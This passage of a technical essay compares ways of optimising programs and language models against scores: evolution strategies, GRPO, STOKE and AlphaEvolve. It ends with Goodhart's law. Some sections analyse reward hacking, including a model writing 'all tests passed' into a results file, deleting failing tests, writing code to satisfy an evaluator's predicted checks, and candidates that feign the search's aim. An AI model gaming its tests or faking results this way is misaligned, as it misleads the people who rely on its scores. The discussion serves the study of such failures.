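Adding noise of size σ to each of a network's d weights moves the weights a total distance of about σ√d, so even small noise adds up in a large network. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the ES estimate approaches the ordinary gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the network grows. If σ shrinks more slowly, the estimate can grow without limit, even on a smooth cubic function. The theorem assumes that the score is smooth near the current settings. A count of passed tests is smooth only where it is flat, and there the ordinary gradient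 is zero, so the noise still has to be large enough to reach settings where the count changes.

### Policy gradients

A language model that picks its tokens at random writes a given program x with probability p(x), the product of the probabilities of the program's tokens. If f(x) is the program's score, the model's average score is the sum of p(x) f(x) over all possible programs. Changing the model's weights changes p(x) but not f(x), because a program's score doesn't depend on how likely the model was to write it. The gradient of the average score is therefore the sum of f(x) ∇p(x), where ∇ is the list of derivatives with respect to the weights.

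Nobody can add up all possible programs. But the derivative of log p is ∇p / p, so ∇p(x) can be replaced with p(x) ∇log p(x), and the sum becomes an average over programs that the model actually writes:

∇J = E[f(x) ∇log p(x)]

Suppose the model has written everything except the comparison sign in "x > 6" or "x >= 6". The first version passes all ten tests, and the second passes nine because it wrongly accepts 6. The model gives ">" a probability of 0.6 through a single weight w, with p = 1/(1 + e^−w). The derivative of log p is then 0.4 for ">" and −0.6 for ">=", so the slope is

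0.6 × 1.0 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 × (−0.6) = 0.024

and raising w improves the average score. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a network, supplies the 0.4 and the −0.6, and the evaluator supplies only the numbers 1.0 and 0.9. A policy gradient thus needs full access to the model but treats the evaluator as a black box.

Individual samples are very noisy. A sampled ">" contributes 0.4 and a sampled ">=" contributes −0.54, although the true slope is 0.024. The remedy is to subtract the average score, here 0.96, before multiplying. The contributions become 0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016 and −0.06 × −0.6 = 0.036, which both point the right way and still average 0.024. (Subtracting a constant is harmless because ∇log p itself averages zero.)

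### Groups and rare successes

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, estimates that average from the model's other attempts at the same task. The model writes a group of programs, often eight, and the training software subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one program in eight passes, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing program gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. Training then makes the tokens of the passing program more likely and those of the failures less likely. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second network to predict the average. Both methods often add a penalty, with strength β, on the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved.

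When all eight programs in a group fail, every score equals the mean, so the group gives no information about how to improve. For a model that passes 1% of the time, this happens in 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of groups. Even with groups of thirty, about 74% contain no pass. A model that passes 99% of the time has the same problem equally often, because all the programs in a group pass and their scores are again equal.

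Partial credit helps here. If the score is the share of tests passed, programs in a group can score differently even when none passes every test, and GRPO can favour those that pass more. ES also needs scores to differ, but it usually scores each perturbed model on many problems, so one extra success on any of them is enough to create a difference. If no perturbed model can solve any of the problems, an all-or-nothing score gives ES no direction either.

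### The cost of many settings

Backpropagation computes the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass. Estimating them from scores alone by changing one weight at a time takes at least one extra evaluation per weight. Moving the weights along random directions avoids this, but each mirrored pair of evaluations, one step forward and one step back, measures only the slope along its own direction.

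Suppose the score is roughly linear nearby, with true gradient g. A mirrored pair then gives the estimate (g·ε)ε, where g·ε is the sum of the products of matching entries in g and ε. The average of this estimate is g, but its squared length is on average d + 2 times that of g, where d is the number of settings. With a thousand settings, almost all of a single estimate is therefore perpendicular to g, and it takes about a thousand pairs before the average points mostly along g.

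Nesterov and Spokoiny proved in 2017 that, on convex functions, methods of this kind need up to about d times as many steps as gradient descent. For noisy convex problems with two evaluations per step, Duchi, Jordan, Wainwright and Wibisono showed in 2015 that the error after the same number of steps is about √d times that of gradient-based methods, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. The two results are compatible because the error in noisy problems shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, so making up a factor of √d takes about d times as many steps.

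These results are discouraging for a model with seven billion weights, but they describe cases in which every direction can matter. If the score depends on only a few combinations of weights, noise in the other directions has little effect on it. Pre-trained language models may be like this. In 2023, Malladi and colleagues argued that the number of steps needed by MeZO, their method for adapting language models, depends on how many directions the loss curves strongly in rather than on d. Policy gradients avoid the problem because backpropagation gives ∇log p exactly for every weight. Their noise comes from the sampled tokens and tends to grow with the length of the answer.

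### From two evaluations to a million

Spall published the two-evaluation method in 1992 as simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). Evolution strategies date from the 1960s, but they became popular for neural networks after Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used them in 2017 to train networks to play games and control simulated robots. Their version splits easily across many machines because the machines only have to exchange scores. Each machine can recreate the others' noise from a random seed, a number that fixes the whole sequence of random draws.

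Sarkar and colleagues give the largest population in that work, the number of perturbed versions per step, as 1,440, whereas Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, put it at 10,000 or more. They also disagree about MeZO, which applied SPSA's single random direction to language models and saved a lot of memory by avoiding backpropagation. Qiu and colleagues describe its results as no better than other baselines, while Sarkar and colleagues describe the results of MeZO and related methods as comparable to ordinary full fine-tuning (fine-tuning means further training of an existing model).

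#### EGGROLL

Sarkar and colleagues wanted populations far larger than MeZO's two, but every perturbed version has its own noise for every weight, and a graphics processor is slow at multiplying by thousands of different large matrices. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row of random numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The processor then does the main multiplication with the shared, unperturbed weights for the whole population at once, and adds a correction for each version, which takes little computation. EGGROLL ran at up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model.

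Every row of such a noise matrix is a multiple of every other row, but the update averages many of these matrices and isn't restricted in the same way. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that restricting the noise adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at a width of 4,096, if the score is locally linear. They also replaced each mirrored pair with one evaluation, using the other members of the population as the baseline. With equal running time, this improved on EGGROLL in eleven of fourteen settings and was never significantly worse.

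Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch with 8-bit integer weights. With a population of 1,048,576, its test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size. But the largest run took about 180 times as many processor hours, and a population of two did much worse. Their objective here was also cross-entropy, not a test score.

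The EGGROLL paper fine-tuned RWKV, a type of language model that needs little memory per answer, by scoring answers only as right or wrong. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, EGGROLL reached 35%, compared with 23% for GRPO given the same hardware and time. Some of the advantage probably comes from the choice of model, because EGGROLL could generate 1,024 answers at once on the processor, compared with 64 for GRPO. On Qwen models, which are ordinary transformers, the two methods performed about equally.

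#### PolyStep

Le's method, PolyStep, places its trial points more systematically. It divides the settings into small blocks. For a block of eight settings, it evaluates the nine corners of a randomly rotated simplex (the eight-dimensional counterpart of a triangle) around the current point. It then moves the block towards a weighted average of the corners. A corner with loss C has a weight proportional to e^(−C/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the best corners dominate. Le proves that the weighted directions cannot cancel out unless all the corners have the same loss.

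In the main test, Le trained a network of spiking neurons, which output 1 when their accumulated input crosses a threshold and 0 otherwise, much as candidate A does. The network trained with PolyStep classified 93.0% of handwritten digits correctly, against 79.6% for the best tuned gradient-free alternative with the same number of evaluations. OpenAI's version of ES did better than PolyStep on two other tasks, a network whose attention made hard choices and a logic problem with 5,000 variables.

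With blocks of eight, PolyStep needs at least 9,000 evaluations per full step to search 8,000 settings. An attempt to train a network of 4.2 million weights from scratch produced results close to random guessing. In a comparison over ten random seeds, Le did not establish an advantage for the exponential weights over simpler ones, so the placement of the points, or the reduced set of directions that the method searches, may explain most of the gain.

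### Thirty versions of a language model

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters using a population of 30, which is surprising against this background. They first released the result in September 2025, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. The February 2026 version adds stronger baselines, and ICML lists the paper among its 2026 papers.

Each step of the algorithm starts with thirty random seeds. For each seed, the software adds normal noise with σ = 0.001 to every weight, lets the perturbed model answer the training problems, records its average reward, and subtracts the same noise again. The model always takes the likeliest token, so all differences in reward come from the weights. The software then subtracts the mean of the thirty rewards and divides by their standard deviation, which gives each version a normalised reward Z. The update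 is

θ ← θ + α · (1/30) · Σ Zₙεₙ

with α = 0.0005. Storing only the seeds saves memory, since the software can regenerate each εₙ when it needs it. Qiu and colleagues left out mirrored pairs and other common improvements to show what the basic method can do.

In Countdown, the model has to reach a target using given numbers and basic arithmetic, for example making 17 from 49, 41 and 73. (One solution is 49 − (73 − 41).) They trained on 200 problems for 500 steps, about three million answers in all, and tested on 2,000 others. The reinforcement learning methods, meaning PPO and GRPO in several versions, had the same number of answers. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

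| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, first version | GRPO, stronger version | Dr.GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
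| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 46.9 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

The first version of GRPO used groups of thirty here, and groups of eight gave similar results. Dr.GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, had no KL penalty here.

ES has the highest score for every model, but its lead depends heavily on the GRPO software. The first version barely learned anything on the smallest Qwen model, which could easily be mistaken for a basic weakness of reinforcement learning, but the stronger version reached 13.0% and Dr.GRPO came within a point of ES. On the 3B model, ES still leads by almost 17 points. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of penalty and learning rate for PPO and the first GRPO version, but describe only standard settings for the stronger versions, so more tuning might narrow the gap further.

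On mathematics problems, ES performed about as well as published models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues had no separate validation set, so they chose among saved versions of the ES model by their results on the same benchmarks they reported, which may slightly inflate the ES scores.

No one has yet explained why thirty directions are enough. In seven billion dimensions, an average over thirty random directions is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, with a cosine of about 0.00007. Consistent with this, the changes in weight sizes after Countdown training looked much like those of a random walk. Apparently, most of the movement does nothing, and a tiny useful part accumulates over hundreds of steps. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a small number of directions may matter in a language model, and leave this for future work.

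### Whether ES games its score less

Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is "inherently less susceptible to reward-hacking" than reinforcement learning. If true, this would matter for program search, because choosing ES would narrow the gap between the score and the intended goal.

Their evidence comes from training Qwen-2.5-7B to give shorter answers. The reward was the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct answer. It didn't depend on whether the answer was right, so for the training question "3 + 5 =", any single character earned the maximum reward. They used two training questions and eight test questions, and ran each setting four times.

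GRPO sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols when it had no KL penalty or a weak one (β = 0.01). ES never did, although it had no penalty and reached similar rewards. GRPO also avoided this failure when β was 0.0167 or more, and at β = 0.0167 its mean reward was 0.911, between those of the two best ES settings (0.889 and 0.919). ES therefore avoided the failure without the penalty that GRPO needed, which is useful in practice because nobody knows the right penalty in advance. But the experiment doesn't show that ES is inherently resistant to this failure.

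The sample is also small, with four runs at each of three noise levels. If a method games the reward in half of all runs, four runs will all be clean about 6% of the time. Even twelve clean runs are compatible with a true rate of about 20%. The comparison of reliability is also weak. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's rewards varied 15.5 times as much between runs as ES's. That number matches the largest GRPO standard deviation divided by the smallest ES one (0.062 and 0.004), whereas the averages in the same table differ by a factor of about nine.

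Neither method had raised the reward very far. The reward is 1 for a perfect match in length and 0 for a difference of 2,000 characters, so a mean of 0.889 means missing the target by about 220 characters on average. Most ES answers were close to the target, so some long ones must have pulled the mean down. Stronger optimisation might have produced gaming that these runs did not. A short, ordinary-looking wrong answer would also have received the full reward. Qiu and colleagues used the KL divergence as a stand-in for how well the model still answered questions, but a mean over all answers could easily miss a few wrong ones of this kind.

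#### What smoothing can filter out

They give two reasons why ES should resist gaming. One is that ES optimises the average score of a neighbourhood of models, while reinforcement learning optimises a single solution, and a gamed solution usually doesn't have good neighbours. This overstates the difference, because the policy gradient also optimises an average, over the model's outputs. But ES does filter out some exploits. Suppose a fault in the evaluator gives candidate A full marks whenever t is between 3.20 and 3.21. With σ = 2, this adds at most 0.0006 to the smoothed score, so ES would miss it.

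A fault that gave full marks to every t below 5 would remain after smoothing, and ES would move towards it as readily as towards the right answer. Exploits in program writing are probably more like this one. A model that has learned to write "all tests passed" into the results file will most likely still do so after each weight changes by 0.001. ES can only use noise that leaves most of the model's abilities intact, and there is no obvious reason why such noise would remove the exploit while keeping the useful abilities.

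The other reason is that GRPO and ES find exploits differently. GRPO samples tokens at random, so it occasionally produces an unlikely symbol, and if that symbol earns a high reward, training makes it more likely. The perturbed models in ES always output their most likely token, so an exploit that the original model would produce in one of a thousand sampled answers never appears unless the noise makes it the top choice. This may explain the meaningless symbols. It suggests that ES finds rare exploits later, but this doesn't protect against common exploits or ones that a longer search eventually reaches.

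Other work from the same laboratory uses a more carefully designed reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) use ES to train models to judge whether they know an answer. A simple reward would give a point whenever the model's claim to know or not know matches whether its answer is right. Park and colleagues warn that this invites reward hacking, because a model could earn every point by deliberately answering every question wrongly and saying it doesn't know. They therefore give one point for a correct answer and another for an accurate claim, so a model that games the reward this way earns half as much as one that answers correctly and says it knows.

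## Searching over program text, and choosing a method

ES and policy gradients improve programs indirectly, by changing the weights of the model that writes them. A search can instead change the program's text directly. It needs a source of new candidates and an evaluator to rank them, but no access to model weights, and it produces a program that people can read.

### Sampling many candidates

The simplest search of this kind is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n programs for the same task, the evaluator scores them all, and the search keeps the highest-scoring one. If each program passes with probability p, independently of the others, at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a batch of 100 contains a passing program about 63% of the time.

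Chen and colleagues found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems when it generated one program per problem. When it generated 100 per problem, at least one passed the tests on 70.2% of the problems. But the higher figure comes from using the same tests to select a program and to evaluate it, and generating more programs also gives wrong ones more chances to pass.

Best-of-n wastes information, because the model writes the hundredth program without using the scores of the first 99. A search that edits its best program so far can build on partial success.

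### Random edits and a proof

STOKE, which Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) presented in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, makes its edits at random. It is a superoptimiser, a program that takes a short stretch of machine code without loops and looks for the fastest code that does the same job. It ranks candidates by a cost, where lower is better:

cost = wrong output bits + penalties for errors + estimated running time

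STOKE counts the wrong bits by comparing the candidate's results with the original's on 32 randomly generated inputs. It penalises errors such as reading memory the program isn't allowed to use. It estimates the running time by adding up the average delay of each instruction.

At each step, STOKE changes one instruction's operation or one of its operands, swaps two instructions, or replaces an instruction entirely. It always accepts an edit that lowers the cost. If the edit raises the cost by Δ, STOKE accepts it with probability e^(−βΔ), where β = 0.1. An edit that adds 10 to the cost has a 37% chance of being accepted, and one that adds 50 has a 0.7% chance. Accepting some bad edits lets the search move on from a program that no single edit can improve. STOKE draws the random number for this decision before it runs the tests. That number sets the highest cost it would accept, so it can stop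 testing as soon as a candidate exceeds that limit.

Passing 32 tests is weak evidence that two programs always agree, since a single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. When a candidate passes them all, STOKE gives it and the original to a theorem prover. The prover either proves that they produce the same results from every starting state, under some simplifying assumptions about memory, or finds an input on which they differ, which becomes a new test. STOKE uses tests to guide the search because it can run nearly 500,000 of them a second, whereas the prover manages fewer than 100 comparisons a second. If the original program does what its users want, a proof closes the second gap almost completely.

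Schkufza and colleagues gave STOKE 30 minutes to find correct code from a random start, and another 30 to make correct code faster, on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines. For a multiplication routine from the OpenSSL cryptography library, it produced an 11-instruction version that ran 1.6 times as fast as the output of the compiler gcc at full optimisation, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version. The random start mattered because STOKE's solution uses a different algorithm from the original. Reaching it through small edits to the original would have meant building the new version alongside the old one, which would have worsened the score until the old one could be removed.

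### Partial credit

Under an all-or-nothing score, every failing candidate scores the same, so neither a text search nor GRPO has any signal to guide it until some candidate passes. Besides counting the share of tests passed, people who build evaluators often give partial credit for outputs that are nearly right or programs that run faster.

The details of the scoring can decide whether the search works at all. Suppose the right result is 1111 in register a, and a candidate leaves 0000 there but puts 1111 in register d. A strict count gives four wrong bits, the worst possible score. Schkufza and colleagues changed the count so that a right value in the wrong register gets only a small penalty. STOKE found correct code for the OpenSSL routine with the new count, but did little better than random search in the same time with the strict one.

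Scoring programs by how close their output is to the right answer can also mislead the search, because a program can come close without containing any part of the right computation. One of STOKE's test problems was to round a number up to the next power of two. The answer in binary has a single 1, so a program that always returns zero gets just one bit wrong per test and scores almost as well as a correct program. STOKE couldn't solve this problem from a random start, or two others where a simple wrong program was one bit away from the right answer. It still did well on all three when it started from the original code.

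Each addition to a score is another proxy, and it can fail independently of the tests. The share of tests passed, for example, gives 0.6 to a program that answers 0 to all ten threshold tests. STOKE's estimate of running time ignores that a processor can execute several instructions at once, so STOKE times its best few candidates on real hardware before choosing between them. Combining the additions also requires deciding how much each one counts. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) writes STOKE's cost function with one weight on correctness and another on speed, and the ratio of the two determines how many wrong bits a given gain in speed can offset.

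Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, avoid this trade by giving every correct program a higher score than any incorrect one. KernelFoundry searches for fast programs for graphics processors, and scores them as follows:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Fails to compile | 0 |
| Compiles, but gives wrong results | 0.1 |
| Correct | 0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, speed-up / target) |

The default target is twice the speed of a standard implementation. With that target, a correct program that is no faster than the standard one scores 0.75. Speed can't make up for failing the tests. But a program with one wrong number gets the same 0.1 as a program that outputs only zeros, so the score can't guide the search until a program passes.

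Starting from a correct program removes most of this difficulty. *Frontier-Eng* (2026), a benchmark of 47 engineering tasks such as charging a battery quickly without overheating it, begins every task with a solution that meets all the hard constraints. Its evaluator checks the constraints and computes a separate score, which counts only if all the constraints are met. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* similarly tells users to supply code that already works and only needs improving.

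### Language models as editors

Most random edits break a program. Genetic programming, including bug-repair systems such as GenProg, uses hand-written edit rules, and good ones are hard to design. A language model can write the edits instead, using what it has learned about code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with FunSearch in 2023, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions to whole files.

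An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator. In each of many rounds, the software takes a parent program and a few other good ones from an archive and puts their code and scores into a prompt for a language model. The model returns edits, each with a block of code to find and a block to replace it. The software applies the edits to the parent, compiles the result if the language requires it (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026), and runs the evaluator. Easy tests can come first so that poor candidates never reach the slow ones. The software then adds the new program and its scores to the archive. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a full archive discards programs for reasons such as a low score or too little diversity.

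Keeping only the highest scorers would soon fill the archive with near copies. One remedy, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells by type and keeps the best one in each. KernelFoundry classifies programs by memory use, algorithm and coordination between parallel threads, with four levels for each, which gives 64 cells. A slow program with an unusual algorithm can survive in its own cell and later become the parent of a fast one. Another remedy is to run several separate populations, called islands, and occasionally exchange programs between them. AlphaEvolve combines ideas from both.

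FunSearch used millions of model samples, and each evaluation had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points in a wrap-around grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found one with 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples, few enough that Novikov and colleagues could use about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969. Methods with fewer multiplications already existed, but they don't extend to larger matrices in the same way. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

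For the matrix result, AlphaEvolve used black-box search to improve a program that was itself a gradient-based optimiser. It rewrote the program's loss function, noise and settings, and ran the program from many random starts to see how few multiplications it could reach. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a solution that was only approximately right got no credit.

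Novikov and colleagues ran a version that gave the model the same starting program every time, which is close to best-of-n. It did clearly worse on both problems they tried, so the archive contributes something. But the evaluator takes a lot of human work. The user normally provides it, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes, and the search can exploit any loophole in it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. The search software is easier to obtain. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

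### What makes the search succeed

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary loop with 15 language models on eight tasks. They ran each model twice on each task, with 30 generations of ten candidates per run, for 72,000 candidates in all. In two tasks, the loop evolved programs for packing items into bins. In the rest, it evolved equations, prompts and routes between cities.

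Each model's unaided ability, measured by its best result in 12 samples, correlated with its final result, but models with almost equal ability often finished far apart. How often a run improved on its best score so far was a better predictor and explained about twice as much of the variation. How much candidates differed from earlier ones predicted almost nothing. Such differences did help when the candidates in a generation stayed similar to one another, but models whose candidates varied widely mostly stopped improving.

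Part of this is close to circular. Runs on the same task started from the same population, so a run that improves its best score more often will usually end with a higher one. Zhang and colleagues got better evidence by letting a second model write some of the candidates. This model had similar unaided ability but was worse at improving on a parent program. As its share of the candidates grew, results got steadily worse on a route task and a packing task, and less consistently on a prompt task. They acknowledge that swapping models changes other things too, but the result suggests choosing a model by how reliably it improves existing programs. The models were mostly from 2024, so their ranking is out of date.

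In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the edits that newer models made in 121 runs of 100 iterations each. The most common type of edit changed a numerical constant. Edits that changed the program's structure, made it more efficient or brought in an outside library were more likely to raise the score, although the automatic labelling was unreliable for libraries. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines an earlier edit had deleted. On the mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six edits from the starting one, so most of the 100 iterations did not contribute to it.

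Improvements also become rarer as a search continues. *Frontier-Eng* found that their frequency falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the iteration number. The expected number of improvements then grows with the logarithm of the budget, so going from 100 iterations to 1,000 increases the total by only about 50%. Independent samples follow the same pattern, because the latest of t random draws has a 1/t chance of being the best. The pattern alone therefore isn't evidence that a search learns from its history. But *Frontier-Eng* also found that, within a fixed budget, long chains of edits remained important for the hardest improvements, which many short parallel attempts tended to miss.

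### When every score is expensive

If one evaluation takes hours, a search may get only a few dozen. Bayesian optimisation suits this case when the candidates differ in a small number of settings, such as the constants in a program. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, usually a Gaussian process, which gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every setting not yet tried. It then tries the setting with the best prospects, often measured by expected improvement:

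EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − best score so far, 0)]

Suppose the best score so far is 0.80. One setting has a predicted score of 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and another has 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the prediction errors are normally distributed, the expected improvements are 0.0008 and 0.040, so the search tries the second setting even though its predicted score is lower. After each evaluation it updates the model and chooses again.

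DeepMind used Bayesian optimisation to tune its Go program AlphaGo before the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, and reported that its win rate in self-play rose from 50% to 66.5%. Pelleriti and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, with 24 evaluations, to tune the constants of a single evolved program and find out how much of an evolutionary run's gain came from better constants. This is worth checking before paying for a language model to adjust numbers.

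Knowing part of the program's structure can also reduce the number of evaluations needed. Natarajan, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2020), in *Programming by Rewards*, tuned nearly 70 ranking rules in PROSE, a Microsoft system that writes small programs from examples. Each evaluation ran about 740 benchmark tasks. Like ES, their method tries random changes, but it applies them to a rule's output instead of its parameters. If a rule computes one number from three parameters, the search perturbs only that number, then uses ordinary calculus to find the slopes for the parameters. After about 250 evaluations, the rules were competitive with those engineers had tuned by hand over several years.

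A search can also screen candidates before scoring them. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes SIFT, in which a language model ranks proposed changes and only the promising ones are run on the full benchmark. If the model ranks familiar edits higher, it may screen out the unusual ones that the archive is meant to preserve.

#### Prompt programs

Optimisers for chains of language-model calls run the same loop on prompts. Khattab and colleagues reported that DSPy compiled a chain in only minutes. A later DSPy optimiser, MIPRO, uses Bayesian optimisation to choose combinations of instructions and demonstrations.

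GEPA, which Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a language model read the record of a run, including any error messages, and explain in words what went wrong. The model then uses that explanation to rewrite the prompt. GEPA keeps every prompt that does best on at least one training example, even if its average score is poor. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA beat GRPO by up to 20% with up to 35 times fewer runs. Much of that reduction is probably because an error message contains far more information than a score of 0.

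### Choosing a method

| | Surrogate loss | Evolution strategies | Policy gradient | Text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per evaluation | Can be high, since training rarely needs the score | Must be low | Must be low | Can be high |
| Number of parameters | Billions | Billions in a pre-trained model; far fewer from scratch | Billions | Few or none; the program must be short enough to edit |
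| Density of successes | Needs right answers to learn from, not successes | Total scores must differ between perturbed versions | Some groups must contain both better and worse answers | Needs partial credit or a working program to start from |
| Access to weights | Full, with gradients | Full, without gradients | Full, with gradients | None |
| Readable program | Only if the model writes code | Only if the model writes code | Only if the model writes code | Yes |

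Evaluation time often determines which method to use. Qiu and colleagues scored about three million answers for each model in their ES runs. Scoring that many takes 35 days of processor time at one second per answer, and nearly six years at one minute. A text search with a few thousand candidates can use an evaluator that takes an hour per candidate.

The signs of a wrong choice listed below apply to a search that fails to raise its score, so a search that has found a table like candidate B will show none of them.

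A surrogate loss is the natural first choice when many correct answers are available for training, because one backward pass gives a slope for every weight. If the loss keeps falling while the measured score stalls or drops, the surrogate is the wrong choice. A policy gradient optimises the average score itself and suits a model that already succeeds sometimes. If the answers in nearly every group all pass or all fail, training needs problems of a different difficulty or a score that gives partial credit.

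ES makes sense when backpropagation is impossible or takes too much memory, and when evaluations are quick enough to run in large numbers. If most perturbed versions get identical scores, the noise is too small or the task too hard. If they all do far worse than the unperturbed model, the noise is too large.

Text search is the only one of the four that works with a model whose weights are inaccessible. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve leaves the weights unchanged, while a related system, TTT-Discover, trains the model on the problem as it searches. Text search is also better when people have to maintain the result. Google used AlphaEvolve to find a rule, a few lines long, for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning because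 the rule performed better and engineers could read and debug it. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

The method is a poor fit for programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, such as image classifiers. A long plateau, during which the model only adjusts constants or restores lines it has already deleted, can also indicate a poor fit. If only the constants are still changing, Bayesian optimisation can tune them with far fewer evaluations.

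## Why selecting for a high score can lose the goal

Surrogate losses, evolution strategies, policy gradients and text search can all produce a program like candidate B, the table of ten answers. The general problem is well known in economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a pattern seen in statistics is likely to collapse when policymakers start using it as a means of control. This is now called Goodhart's law, and it is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

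Neither wording explains how the collapse happens, and the remedy depends on the cause. Timing a program twice will expose a lucky measurement, but it won't help with a program that edits its own tests.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. It distinguishes four mechanisms, which Garrabrant first set out in the post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

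Regressional Goodhart occurs because an inexact proxy differs from the goal by some error, and picking the highest proxy value also tends to pick a large error. Suppose a search times 1,000 programs that all really take 100 milliseconds, and other activity on the machine adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds to each timing. The fastest reading will be about 84 milliseconds, an apparent speed-up of 16% that disappears when someone times the winner again. Every inexact measure has this problem, but *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes it as the most benign of the four kinds. If nothing else is wrong, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet. The proxy overestimates its value, but a second measurement with independent error corrects that.

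Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which people saw the proxy work. Ten tests are a decent check on programs that people write, because a person whose program passes all ten has usually understood the rule. A search through a million candidates also finds programs that only store the ten answers, and passing the tests is no evidence that such a program would get an eleventh right. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, people fitted too simple a relationship to a narrow range of cases, like a straight line through a short piece of a curve. In the other, the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds faster than it can handle.

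Garrabrant's post illustrates this with a proxy U and a goal V that are correlated, where only points inside a circle of radius n are possible. Selecting the point with the highest U from larger and larger samples at first improves both. But the highest U in the circle is at U = n, V = 0, so when the sample is large enough, the selected point is near there and V is back at its average.

Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene on the proxy instead of only selecting by it. A pass rate rises when programs improve, but also when someone deletes failing tests. Manheim and Garrabrant call the latter metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades. Other interventions act on a common cause of the proxy and the goal, or on a step between them. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that choosing among finished algorithms by their test results can't produce this effect, because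 the choice doesn't change how well an algorithm performs. The effect becomes possible when the candidates or the people running the search can alter the tests or the recorded results.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goal. In program search, that agent could be a language model that has learned how evaluators usually work, predicts what this one will check, and writes code to satisfy those checks. Manheim and Garrabrant use "cobra effect" for cases where an incentive creates the problem, after a story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Training a model on its test scores creates such an incentive. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add in *Embedded Agency* that an adversary may also arise during the search, since a sufficiently rich space of candidates can contain some that do their own optimising.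 Such a candidate would have a reason to appear to share the search's aim.

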